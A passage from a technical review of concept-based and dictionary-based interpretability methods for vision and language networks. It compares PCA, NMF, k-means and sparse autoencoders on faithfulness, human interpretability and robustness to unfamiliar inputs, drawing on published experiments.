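Even a perfect match can't confirm that the network uses these components. In the two-row NMF example, the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) can reproduce the same activations as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rest of the network receives the same numbers either way, so no test of its output can distinguish the two dictionaries.

The number of classes also affects how much a low KL divergence shows. ResNet-34 has 512 channels before its final layer. With four classes, the probabilities depend only on the differences between four scores, so they depend on at most three directions in the activations. Errors in the other 509 directions, however large, would not change the KL divergence. FACE's low divergence on CelebA is therefore weak evidence about the network's features. Matching the probabilities across ImageNet's 1,000 classes is a much stricter test.

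If the approximation replaces activations at an earlier layer, the network can also reach the same output through different activations in later layers. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2 in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained sparse autoencoders on one layer's activations with three different training objectives, then compared three autoencoders that increased the model's loss by similar amounts.

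| Training goal | Columns used per token | Increase in loss | Error in later layers | Similar columns in a second run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the layer's activations | 69.4 | 0.145 | low | yes |
| Match the model's output | 27.5 | 0.144 | much higher | no |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | low | yes |

The autoencoder trained only on the output needed the fewest columns, but it changed the activations in every later layer. Its columns also differed between training runs, which means that many different sets of features can produce nearly the same output, and at least some of them can't be the features the network uses.

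There is still a good case for matching the output, because a feature that has no effect on it may reflect a pattern in the data that the network never uses. Braun and colleagues argue that autoencoders trained only to reconstruct activations use part of their capacity on such patterns. This would explain why these autoencoders needed more than twice as many columns as those trained to match the output to reach the same loss. Training to match the later activations as well as the output kept most of the reduction in columns and removed most of the difference in those activations. Matching both is stronger evidence than matching the output alone, although it can't rule out every alternative dictionary.

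*FaCT* (2025) instead builds sparse autoencoders into an image classifier, so that the concepts are part of the computation that produces the prediction. This avoids having to show that a separate approximation uses the same features as the network, but it requires a specially designed network and can't explain an ordinary ResNet that is already trained.

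## Are the most accurate reconstructions also the easiest to understand?

In the main experiment on this question, Zhang and colleagues found that PCA preserved a network's predictions best, but its components were the hardest for people to understand. NMF was almost as faithful and much easier to understand.

### How a component becomes an explanation

A dictionary column for the last stage of ResNet-50 is a list of 2,048 numbers. Readers can't interpret these numbers directly, so explanation methods show them the images in which the component's code is largest.

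A heat map is often added to show where in an image a component is active. ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, arranges the component's codes for that image back into the 7 × 7 grid, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and highlights the area where they exceed 0.5. Because of the rescaling, the map highlights something even when the component is barely active, so we also need to know how large the codes were before rescaling.

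An importance score estimates how much the component affects the class. Many of these scores derive from TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. TCAV measures how quickly the class score g changes when the activations a move along a direction v. For a small step ε, this rate is about

(g(a + εv) − g(a − εv)) / 2ε

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes TCAV's importance score as the fraction of a class's images on which the concept has a positive effect. This fraction ignores the size of the effect, so a component that raises every image's class score slightly and one that raises every score a lot both get 100%. If g is linear, as it is in ResNet-50 after pooling, a component changes the class score at the same rate for every image. The fraction is then either 0% or 100%, so it can't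 rank the components that raise the score.

ConceptSHAP, another method in the survey, uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a concept to every possible set of the other concepts.

TCAV doesn't find the concepts itself. A person has to think of a concept, such as stripes, and supply example images of it.

### ACE: clusters of image segments

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations) finds concepts without human labels. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied it to 100 ImageNet classes and the convolutional network Inception-V3. For each class, it works as follows:

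1. Cut 50 images of the class into segments of similar colour and texture, at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments per image).
2. Fit each segment into a full-sized input, with grey around it, and record a late layer's activations.
3. Run k-means with 25 clusters, and keep only the 40 segments closest to each centre.
4. Discard clusters that are small or come from only a few images, and rank the rest by TCAV score.

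Surprisingly, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them.

Thirty people also evaluated ACE's concepts. In the first test, they picked the image that didn't belong out of a set of six, and were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that humans had labelled. In the second, they preferred four segments of one concept to four random segments of the same class 96% of the time. When they described the concept in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym.

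The near-perfect result in the first test is partly due to step 3, which removes segments that fit their cluster poorly. The clusters can also overlap in meaning. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the concepts' importance by adding and removing them in 1,000 new images. The five most important concepts were enough to reach about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them caused errors on more than 80% of the images that the network had classified correctly. They also scattered examples of a class's four most important concepts on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages. The concepts therefore affect the network's predictions, but the tests change pixels, so they can't measure how well the cluster centres represent the network's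 activations.

Zhang and colleagues' main criticism of ACE is that nobody can turn its explanation back into a prediction to see what has been lost. The losses could be large. Fifty images at three resolutions give about 7,250 segments, and ACE keeps at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of them. Some of the discarded segments are repeats, because the three resolutions cover the same pixels, but we can't tell how much else is missing. ACE also ignores how far each remaining segment is from the centre of its cluster.

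Researchers have continued to use ACE despite this. *FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a faster way to compute concept directions, includes it as one of two test cases.

### ICE: splitting a class score into components

ICE factorises the activation vectors at every position instead of clustering segments. Since U V^T approximates the activations, we can run the rest of the network on it. If the rest is only pooling and a linear layer, we can also calculate exactly what each component contributes to a class score.

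Let a_p be the activation vector at position p. With k components and no offset, it equals

a_p = u_p1 v₁ + … + u_pk v_k + r_p

where r_p is the residual, the part that the approximation misses. Pooling averages both sides over the positions. Write ū_j for the average code of component j, and r̄ for the average residual. The final layer multiplies the pooled activations by the class's weights w and adds a bias b, so the class score is

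ū₁(w·v₁) + … + ū_k(w·v_k) + w·r̄ + b

The importance of component j is w·v_j, which is the same for every image. Multiplying it by ū_j gives the component's contribution to the score of one image. The term w·r̄ is the part of the score that the components don't explain.

For example, take the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the pooled activations (3, 0). As we saw earlier, the best non-negative codes are 1.2 and 0, which leave a residual of (0.6, −1.2). If the class weights are (2, −0.5) and there is no bias, the class score is 6. The importance of the first component is 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, so it contributes 1.2 × 3.5 = 4.2. The second contributes nothing, and the residual accounts for the other 1.8, or 30% of the score.

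PCA adds the term w·μ to the score, where μ is the mean activation. If we fit PCA to images of dogs, the average dog's score comes entirely from this term and the bias, because PCA's codes average zero. The components therefore explain only why one dog scores higher or lower than average, and don't explain why the network recognises dogs.

In earlier layers, the class score is not a linear function of the activations, so a component's effect on it can differ between images. For these layers, ICE averages TCAV's rate of change over the calibration data. Zhang and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, where no averaging is needed.

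### Which method kept the predictions?

Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness by the share of unchanged labels and the relative error in the score of each image's true class, the two measures introduced earlier. In the worked example, the score falls from 6 to 4.2, a relative error of 30%. With a linear final layer, the change in the score equals the residual term w·r̄.

The researchers tested PCA, NMF and k-means on two versions of ResNet-50, one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one for the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset. They fitted each method separately to each class, with 5 to 50 components in steps of five, and tested it on images they had not used for fitting.

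PCA was the most faithful method on both measures, followed by NMF and then k-means. The methods ranked in the same order on reconstruction error in the earlier comparison on three networks. All three became more faithful with more components. NMF was close to PCA with few components but fell further behind as the number increased. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to NMF's sign restriction, its lack of an offset, and its need to rearrange all its directions whenever it adds one.

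The label test was fairly lenient, because only the top five classes were candidates. Agreement would be harder to achieve with all 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that where explanations must be exact, people could use the approximation itself as the classifier, so that the explanation describes the model making the predictions. With 30 or more components, PCA and NMF would lose 2% to 5% in accuracy. But each class has its own dictionary, so we would first need to narrow down the classes, which may require the original network.

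### Which components could people recognise?

To test interpretability, Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 people online. Each person saw only one method on one network, which left about 17 people per group. In each trial, they saw an image with one component's area highlighted, along with five sets of example images, each for a different component of the same class. They had to choose the set that matched the highlighted area, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then described each component in one or two words.

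| Network and dataset | NMF | k-means | PCA | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | NMF and k-means beat PCA |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | NMF beat k-means and PCA |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | NMF and k-means beat PCA |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001). Its lead over k-means was significant only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, the eight-point lead could be due to chance (p = 0.159). The paper's text also reports that k-means beat PCA, but on Inception-V3 this difference was far from significant (p = 0.754).

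People didn't seem to notice when an explanation was poor. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, the PCA group got 37.8% of the answers right but rated its confidence at 78.3%. The NMF group got nearly twice as many right and was about equally confident, at 77.7%. Ratings of satisfaction and completeness also rarely differed between groups. Users' opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it.

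The participants' descriptions were less conclusive. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the participants' words were and found significant differences between methods only for birds, where people agreed less about PCA's components than about those from the other methods.

The k-means results aren't a direct test of ACE, because the researchers clustered activations at single positions rather than activations of image segments. They assumed that both approaches would give similar concepts.

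### Why PCA's components are hard to read

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two features, eyes and mouths. We can apply their example to the four activations (4, 1), (5, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 5) by supposing that the first channel responds to eyes and the second to mouths. PCA's first direction, measured from the mean, is (1, −1)/√2. A high code along it means more eye and less mouth than average, and a low code means the reverse. A high code along the second direction means more of both. Neither direction corresponds to a single part of a face. NMF can use one component for eyes and another for mouths, and k-means finds one centre that is mostly eye and another that is mostly mouth.

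The study's presentation of PCA may have worsened its results. The example images came from the high end of each direction, so participants never saw what a strongly negative code looked like. The researchers also fitted ten components for each class and showed only the five with the highest importance. Because PCA directions have no natural sign, an importance of 3 could just as well be −3. If "highest" meant most positive, the choice of components was partly arbitrary. PCA might do better if people could see both ends of each direction.

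### CRAFT: crops and sub-concepts

CRAFT also uses NMF, but on random crops of the images. Fel and colleagues prefer crops to ACE's segments because the grey filling around each segment can affect the activations, whereas many networks were already trained on crops.

They also criticise ICE, saying it treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This doesn't match the method Zhang and colleagues describe, in which all positions share one dictionary.

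Since CRAFT's codes have no location, it produces heat maps by tracing each code back to the pixels. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential components were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, both common in pictures of people shovelling. An ordinary heat map could show that the astronaut's trousers mattered, but not what the network had identified them as.

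Some components remain hard to understand. Fel and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse, which merges different concepts of the same class near the output. To split such a component into sub-concepts, they take the 10% of crops with the highest codes for it, collect those crops' activations from an earlier layer, and run NMF again. Users can repeat the process.

In a test of this, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people had to find the odd one out among five crops of the same class.

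| Group | Original components | Sub-concepts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| Others | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

The improvement is small, and for the experts it could be due to chance. In a second test, both groups saw a crop and chose whether the sub-concept's cluster or the original component's cluster suited it better. They chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This is good evidence that the sub-concepts look more coherent, but a smaller group of similar images usually would, whether or not the network treats it as a unit.

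### Sobol importance

CRAFT measures importance by making larger changes than TCAV does. It multiplies each code by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. Let M_j be the random number for component j, and Y the resulting class score. The total Sobol index of component j is

S_j = E[Var(Y | all the random numbers except M_j)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when we fix all the other random numbers and vary only M_j. It includes the effects that component j has in combination with other components.

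With a linear final layer there are no such combined effects, and the index has a simple form. If c_j is the component's contribution to the score, the random number changes it to M_j c_j, which has variance c_j²/12. The 12 cancels, so

S_j = c_j² / (c₁² + … + c_k²)

Contributions of 4, 2 and −4 give indices of 0.44, 0.11 and 0.44. The index doesn't show whether a component raises or lowers the score, so a user needs to check the sign separately.

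Fel and colleagues compared rankings by Sobol indices and by TCAV scores on 100,000 ImageNet images. When they deleted components in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking. It also rose faster when they added components back. The same was true for PCA and two other methods. The test somewhat favours Sobol indices, though, because it sets codes to zero and the indices measure what happens when codes shrink towards zero.

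### Do the explanations help people predict the network?

Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do, because people can recognise a component without understanding the network. Participants studied images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output on new images with no explanation. The utility score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

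| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without heat maps | ACE | Best ordinary heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (biased classifier) | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, CRAFT raised average accuracy from 62% to 94%, a large effect even with only 32 people in the CRAFT group. On the leaves, its lead over the best ordinary heat map was tiny. On the foxes, where the task was to understand difficult mistakes, people with CRAFT's explanations averaged 52%, little better than guessing, while people with no explanation averaged 60%. So components that people can recognise may still not explain the network's mistakes.

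### Principal components against single neurons

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion about PCA in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. They found that the principal components of activations in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, were both more complete and more interpretable than its individual neurons.

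*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) had already found some evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions. Researchers randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones, and the number of different visual concepts that single channels matched fell by 80%. A method that uses the data might still find directions that are easier to interpret than neurons.

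One of the two ways Dey and colleagues measured completeness was the share of activation variance that a set of directions explains. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, while explaining the same share took 2,782 neurons. PCA was bound to need fewer directions, since it picks the ones that explain the most variance, but the size of the gap shows how strongly the neurons vary together.

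The other measure was the loss of ImageNet accuracy as directions were removed one after another, starting with those of the highest variance. In most layers, removing principal components did more damage than removing the same number of neurons. This is better evidence because it involves the network's output. But removing 42 components also removes much more variance than removing 42 neurons, so we would expect it to do more damage.

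In the user study, 22 participants saw two rows of images for each component or neuron. One row showed the images in order along the direction, and the other showed them shuffled. Participants had to pick the row that changed smoothly. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

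### Why the two results are compatible

The studies by Dey and Zhang compared PCA with different alternatives. PCA can be easier to understand than single neurons but harder to understand than NMF. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared NMF with neurons directly.

| Study | Networks | Comparison | Task | Easier to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
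| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50, Inception-V3 | PCA, NMF, k-means | match a highlighted area to examples | NMF, sometimes tied with k-means |
| Dey and colleagues | AlexNet | PCA, neurons | find the row in the right order | PCA |
| Colin and colleagues | ResNet-50, VGG16 | NMF, neurons | match a new image to examples | NMF |

Results also depend on what people are asked to do. A PCA direction that runs from mouths to eyes changes smoothly, so people can easily put its images in order, but if they see only the eye end, they may not be able to say what the direction represents. Dey and colleagues made two choices that suit PCA. They showed the whole range of each direction, and they took the activations before the nonlinearity, where negative values are normal.

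Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people and kept the results of the 392 who passed their checks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or an NMF component, and nine that didn't. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. For ResNet-50, participants chose correctly 83.5% of the time with NMF components and 78.8% with neurons.

The researchers noticed that people could sometimes succeed just by recognising the subject, for instance if all the activating images showed monkeys and none of the others did. So they repeated the test with contrasting images from the same or related categories. The gap widened, with scores of 85.1% for NMF and 76.2% for neurons. On VGG16, the scores were 81.5% and 77.1%. The advantage of NMF increased with depth in both networks.

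Although the NMF components were easier to understand than the neurons, they affected the class score about as much in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG16. People found ResNet-50 easier to understand than VGG16 when they judged NMF components, but found the two about equally easy when they judged neurons.

The comparison may favour NMF somewhat. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues fitted ten components to its 300 most activating images and chose the one that was strongest in the most images. This component represents the most common pattern among those images, while the neuron has to represent all of them. They left tests of components fitted to a whole layer's activations for future work.

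NMF isn't the easiest to understand for every kind of feature, either. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built artificial edge detectors that varied in three known ways: the spacing of the edges, their angle, and whether dark or light came first. PCA recovered the spacing and the light–dark order but not the angle, and NMF recovered none of them. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions that needn't be at right angles, recovered all three.

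The researchers judged these results by looking at the images, and they warn that people tend to see the patterns they expect. Still, the result makes sense, because NMF suits parts that are either present or absent, such as an eye or a wheel, and the human studies mostly tested classifiers of objects and animals. An edge always has some angle and spacing, and these vary continuously, so a code that starts at zero is an awkward way to represent them.

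## Do the approximations stay faithful on unfamiliar inputs?

These approximations do not reliably stay faithful on unfamiliar inputs. PCA, NMF and k-means fit their directions or centres to a sample, so they can drop a direction that is barely active in the sample but important to the network's output on other inputs. In small transformers, researchers have found approximations that matched the network closely on familiar inputs but not on new ones. There is less evidence on convolutional networks, and it is more mixed.

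### How the fit depends on the sample

Suppose the calibration activations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The single direction (1, 0) reproduces them perfectly, so we drop the second channel. New images then produce (2, 1) and (1, 2). Projecting these onto the old direction gives (2, 0) and (1, 0). The total squared error is 5, half of the new activations' energy. The best single direction for the new activations, (1, 1)/√2, would leave an error of 1, so the other 4 units come from fitting the direction to the calibration activations instead of the new ones.

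Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, derive limits on this extra error. Let λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_c be the eigenvalues of A^T A for the new inputs, and let Δ be the Frobenius distance between the projection onto the old k directions and the projection onto the best k for the new inputs. The extra error is then at least

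½(λ_k − λ_{k+1})Δ²

and at most ½(λ₁ − λ_c)Δ². In the example, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 and Δ is 1, so both limits equal 4.

The leading directions of real activations can change a lot with the input. Lim and colleagues compared the 64 leading directions of one GPT-2 layer's activations on different kinds of text. The distances they measured imply that the directions from ordinary web text covered about 75% of those from newer web text, but only about 25% of those from financial filings. Two random sets of 64 directions would overlap by about 8%. These figures count all 64 directions equally, so they may exaggerate how much of the activations' energy an approximation would lose.

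### A transformer that matches brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested such approximations most directly, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. After "{ [ ]", for example, the only valid closing bracket is "}".

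A transformer can find it through attention. An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query q with the key k_j of each position j so far, and gives that position the weight

w_j = exp(q·k_j) / Σ exp(q·k_i)

The head then outputs the average of the value vectors, using these weights. A position therefore has a large influence if its key has a large dot product with the query.

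The model had two layers, each with one head, and its keys and queries had 32 dimensions. The first layer seemed to compute how deeply each bracket was nested. The second used this depth to attend to the right opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- **Low-rank projection:** they projected the keys and queries onto their top singular vectors.
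- **Clustering:** they replaced each key and query with the nearest k-means centre, using separate centres for keys and queries.
- **One-hot attention:** they gave the highest-scoring position a weight of 1 and all others 0.

They fitted the projection and the centres to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs no calibration data.

The test sets were new in different ways. A string's structure is its order of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types, so "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their matching opening brackets.

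| Test set | What is new | Original model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | the combination of bracket types | about 100% |
| Unseen structures, up to 32 symbols | the structure | nearly 100% |
| Unseen structures, over 32 symbols | the structure | nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | nesting up to 20 deep | about 75% |

### What the simplified models missed

On structures seen in training, four of the 32 dimensions were enough to preserve nearly all the model's predictions. On unseen structures, the four-dimensional version often disagreed with the original model, which was almost always right. Clustering gave similar results. Anyone who studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated how well the model generalises.

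One-hot attention was faithful on every test set except unseen depth, where it was slightly more accurate than the original model. In some deeply nested strings, the original gave the right bracket the highest weight but also gave too much weight to others, which one-hot attention ignores. Testing only the simplified version would therefore overestimate the original's accuracy at unseen depths.

A low-rank projection can erase the difference between a right key and a wrong one. Suppose the query is (3, 1), the right key is (3, 1) and a wrong key is (3, −1). The scores are 10 and 8, so the right key scores higher. If the projection keeps only the first dimension, both keys score 9 and the model can't distinguish them.

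Matching brackets are always an odd number of positions apart, and the leading singular vectors clearly separated odd depths from even ones. When the simplified models made errors on unseen structures, the position they attended to was usually an even number of places from the correct one. They kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the finer information about depth.

Friedman and colleagues also compared the original model with an eight-dimensional approximation on deeply nested strings. At familiar depths, the two made similar mistakes, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. But at depths 11 and 12, the original succeeded in cases where the approximation failed. The researchers' plots suggest that the model may use extra directions for deep nesting, which an approximation fitted to shallower strings would drop.

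### Were unfamiliar inputs really the cause?

An appendix to the paper complicates this explanation. Friedman and colleagues tested the approximations on new strings from the same distribution as the training data. Almost all of these strings had unseen structures, because the number of possible structures grows very quickly with length. The results were nearly identical to those for long strings with unseen structures, so the approximations failed even on strings of the same kind as the calibration data.

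The set of seen structures differed from the others in that its longest string had only 30 symbols, so its high scores may be partly due to short strings being easier. Comparing it with only the shorter unseen structures reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it, because the shortest structures are the most likely to recur.

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The calibration data may lack a direction the model needs, in which case adding data that contains it would help. Or the direction may be present but have too little variance for the approximation to keep it. Low variance better explains failures on strings drawn from the training distribution, since missing data can't easily account for those. Both could contribute to failures at unseen depths.

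Important directions might have low variance because networks can represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, which biases PCA towards the simple features (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, *Representation biases*, 2025). An earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), warns that the most complex and interesting signals might be in the low-variance components.

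### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues repeated the low-rank test on a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained models with four layers and four heads per layer on about 200,000 Java functions, then simplified one head at a time. They measured how often the prediction stayed the same among the characters the original model had predicted correctly.

The approximations were consistently less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.005), although the test compared only three trained models. Faithfulness did not discernibly differ on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. The researchers suggest that code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket, so damage to one head matters less.

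The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. The worst case was a head that helps the model copy earlier words. When the researchers kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, 75% of predictions for repeated words stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61% did in an unseen language. This head was therefore a poor candidate for simplification even in Java, the familiar language.

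They also tested models that turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. They found no discernible gap when the instructions used the verb "jump" in new combinations, but a small, consistent one when the sequences were longer than in training. So unfamiliar inputs don't always make an approximation less faithful.

### Does refitting on the new inputs help?

Friedman and colleagues didn't refit their approximations, but Lim and colleagues did refit sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Lim and colleagues left the codes unchanged and adjusted the dictionary using about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors from the new kind of text.

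One test used prompts that tend to make language models state falsehoods. Replacing a GPT-2 layer's output with the transcoder's reconstruction changed the model's loss by 0.047 with the old dictionary and by only 0.001 with the adjusted one. When the researchers gradually rotated and rescaled the inputs to a small ReLU network, the old dictionary's error rose steadily, while the adjusted one's stayed nearly flat. However, the researchers also used data from the new source to choose the method's settings, so these results show what refitting can achieve when we already have examples of the new inputs.

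The method sometimes needed both of its steps to produce faithful explanations. It first finds the right subspace by rotating the dictionary into the leading directions of the new activations, then refits the dictionary's columns by least squares. Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by how far the model's score for its prediction fell when they removed the 32 most important features, with a larger fall indicating a more faithful explanation. For the GPT-2 transcoder, rotation alone reduced this measure from 0.74 to 0.44, while both steps together raised it to 0.96.

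That rotation reduced every column to 32 of the layer's 768 dimensions, which probably removed information the codes depended on. When the researchers kept 512 dimensions for GPT-2's sparse autoencoders and used rotation alone, the change in loss on the same prompts fell from 0.041 to 0.002. The number of directions kept may therefore matter as much as their alignment.

Computing the codes more carefully doesn't necessarily make an approximation faithful on unfamiliar inputs. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with new combinations of familiar concepts, and the autoencoders often failed to identify which concepts were present. Solving for the codes separately for each input didn't eliminate these failures when the learned dictionary was used, but gave almost perfect results with the true dictionary. NMF also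 solves for the codes of each new input, so by the same reasoning, this step can't make up for a poor dictionary.

Some dictionaries transfer surprisingly well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that features fitted only to text activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet also worked on its image activations, though it calls this finding very preliminary. By contrast, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined inputs designed to make sparse autoencoders fail on GPT-2. The reconstructions became less faithful in later layers, arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

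The problem is most serious when people use an approximation to judge safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still treats the fidelity of simplified models as an open problem. It points out that finding no mechanism for deception in the simplified model doesn't show that the original has none.

### What carries over to convolutional networks?

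The dependence on the sample carries over to other networks because the linear algebra is the same for any activation matrix, but the size of the effect may differ. Attention often has to pick out one position from many, and a small error in a key can change which position gets the most weight. A convolutional classifier such as ResNet-50 instead averages its last feature maps over all positions, and it can often use several visual clues to the same class. This is more like the prediction of spaces and keywords, where the gaps were small, but it is only an analogy. Friedman and colleagues tested neither convolutional networks nor large models.

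Faithfulness also depends on how the inputs change. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) examined small patches of handwritten digits, the kind of input that a first convolutional layer receives. Moving the digits did not change the patches' principal components, while random noise added variance in all directions. An approximation of early layers should therefore stay more faithful on images with moved objects than on noisy images.

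In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022) paired an Inception-V3 model trained to recognise 50 kinds of animal with detectors that flag images unlike the training data. They tested the effect of replacing a layer's activations with reconstructions from a few concept directions.

Concepts fitted only for classification preserved 98% to 99% of the network's above-chance accuracy on animals, but they lost information that helped detectors recognize unfamiliar images. Five detectors kept only 67% to 77% of their above-chance ability to distinguish animal photographs from pictures of places. If a detector originally ranked a random animal photograph as more familiar than a random place 90% of the time, a score of 77% would mean that it now did so 81% of the time.

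Choi and colleagues then added penalties for reconstruction error and for changes in the detector's score, using some unfamiliar images from another dataset. With these changes, the detectors kept 95% to 97% of their ability. Because both penalties were added together, we can't tell from this comparison how much the unfamiliar images contributed. The method also rebuilds activations with a neural network, and its original fit had no penalty for reconstruction error. PCA might therefore have done better from the start.

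Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, fitted sparse autoencoders to ImageNet activations from three vision models, including CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. They trained one linear classifier on the original activations and another on the autoencoders' codes, and tested both on several kinds of image. Each cell gives the accuracy with the original activations, then with the codes.

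| Test images | ResNet | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 80.1% → 78.3% | 83.2% → 83.8% | 79.7% → 81.9% |
| New photographs | 68.6% → 66.4% | 75.0% → 75.5% | 70.2% → 72.5% |
| Sketches | 28.8% → 25.4% | 62.2% → 63.4% | 53.5% → 53.8% |
| Difficult photographs | 5.0% → 2.6% | 58.2% → 61.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% |
| Art and cartoons | 27.3% → 23.2% | 75.2% → 66.3% | 57.5% → 55.8% |

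ResNet, the only convolutional network, lost accuracy on every set. It lost about 2% of its original accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, but 12% on sketches and 15% on art. Olson and colleagues suggest that its features are less general because it was trained only on ImageNet. DINOv2 mostly improved but lost almost nine points on art. The researchers trained a new classifier on the codes, so these results show how useful the codes are, not whether the original network would behave the same.

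Other results are more reassuring. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that dictionaries fitted to ImageNet reconstructed activations for textures and celebrity faces about as accurately as for ImageNet. Kalle and colleagues also compressed networks about as well when the calibration data came from a related dataset. But neither study tested whether individual predictions stay the same on unfamiliar images.

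Compression can also affect some inputs more than others, even when they are all of a familiar kind. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hooker and others, which found that removing weights from vision models mainly hurt performance on a subset of images that people also tended to find difficult. Low-rank compression might do the same, so average accuracy alone is a weak test.

### How to check an approximation

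The most useful check is to fit the approximation on ordinary data and test it on images that differ in known ways. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) provides 75 versions of ImageNet images with changes such as fog and altered brightness. Its rules forbid training on these versions, and it provides separate versions for choosing settings. The same rule makes sense for approximations, because test images used to choose the rank are no longer unfamiliar. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) shows another option: fit a dictionary to each of several datasets and test each dictionary on all of them.

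On each dataset, we should compare the approximation with the original network, not just with the correct labels. *Position* (2026) also recommends random baselines, because common measures of faithfulness can be misleading on unfamiliar data. For PCA, a natural baseline is a projection onto the same number of random directions.

Reporting the worst group's result is also important, whether the groups are classes, types of image or parts of the network. If 15 attention heads kept 98% of predictions and another kept 61%, the average would still be almost 96%.

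Reconstruction error can serve as a warning when there are no labels. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses the unexplained share of variance to decide when to stop relying on a sparse autoencoder. A share above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than using the mean. This check can miss small errors in sensitive directions. It also requires the original activations, which are available when we explain a network but not when a compressed network has replaced it.

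Refitting an approximation on different samples tests whether it is stable. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, recommend this test for methods including PCA and k-means, and found that popular methods often gave unstable results on tabular data. But if every sample comes from the same source, they may all lack the same direction, and the approximation will look stable while failing on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, similarly distinguish fitting the data used to build an explanation from succeeding on later data.

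## Can a convolutional layer be replaced by a cheaper low-rank version?

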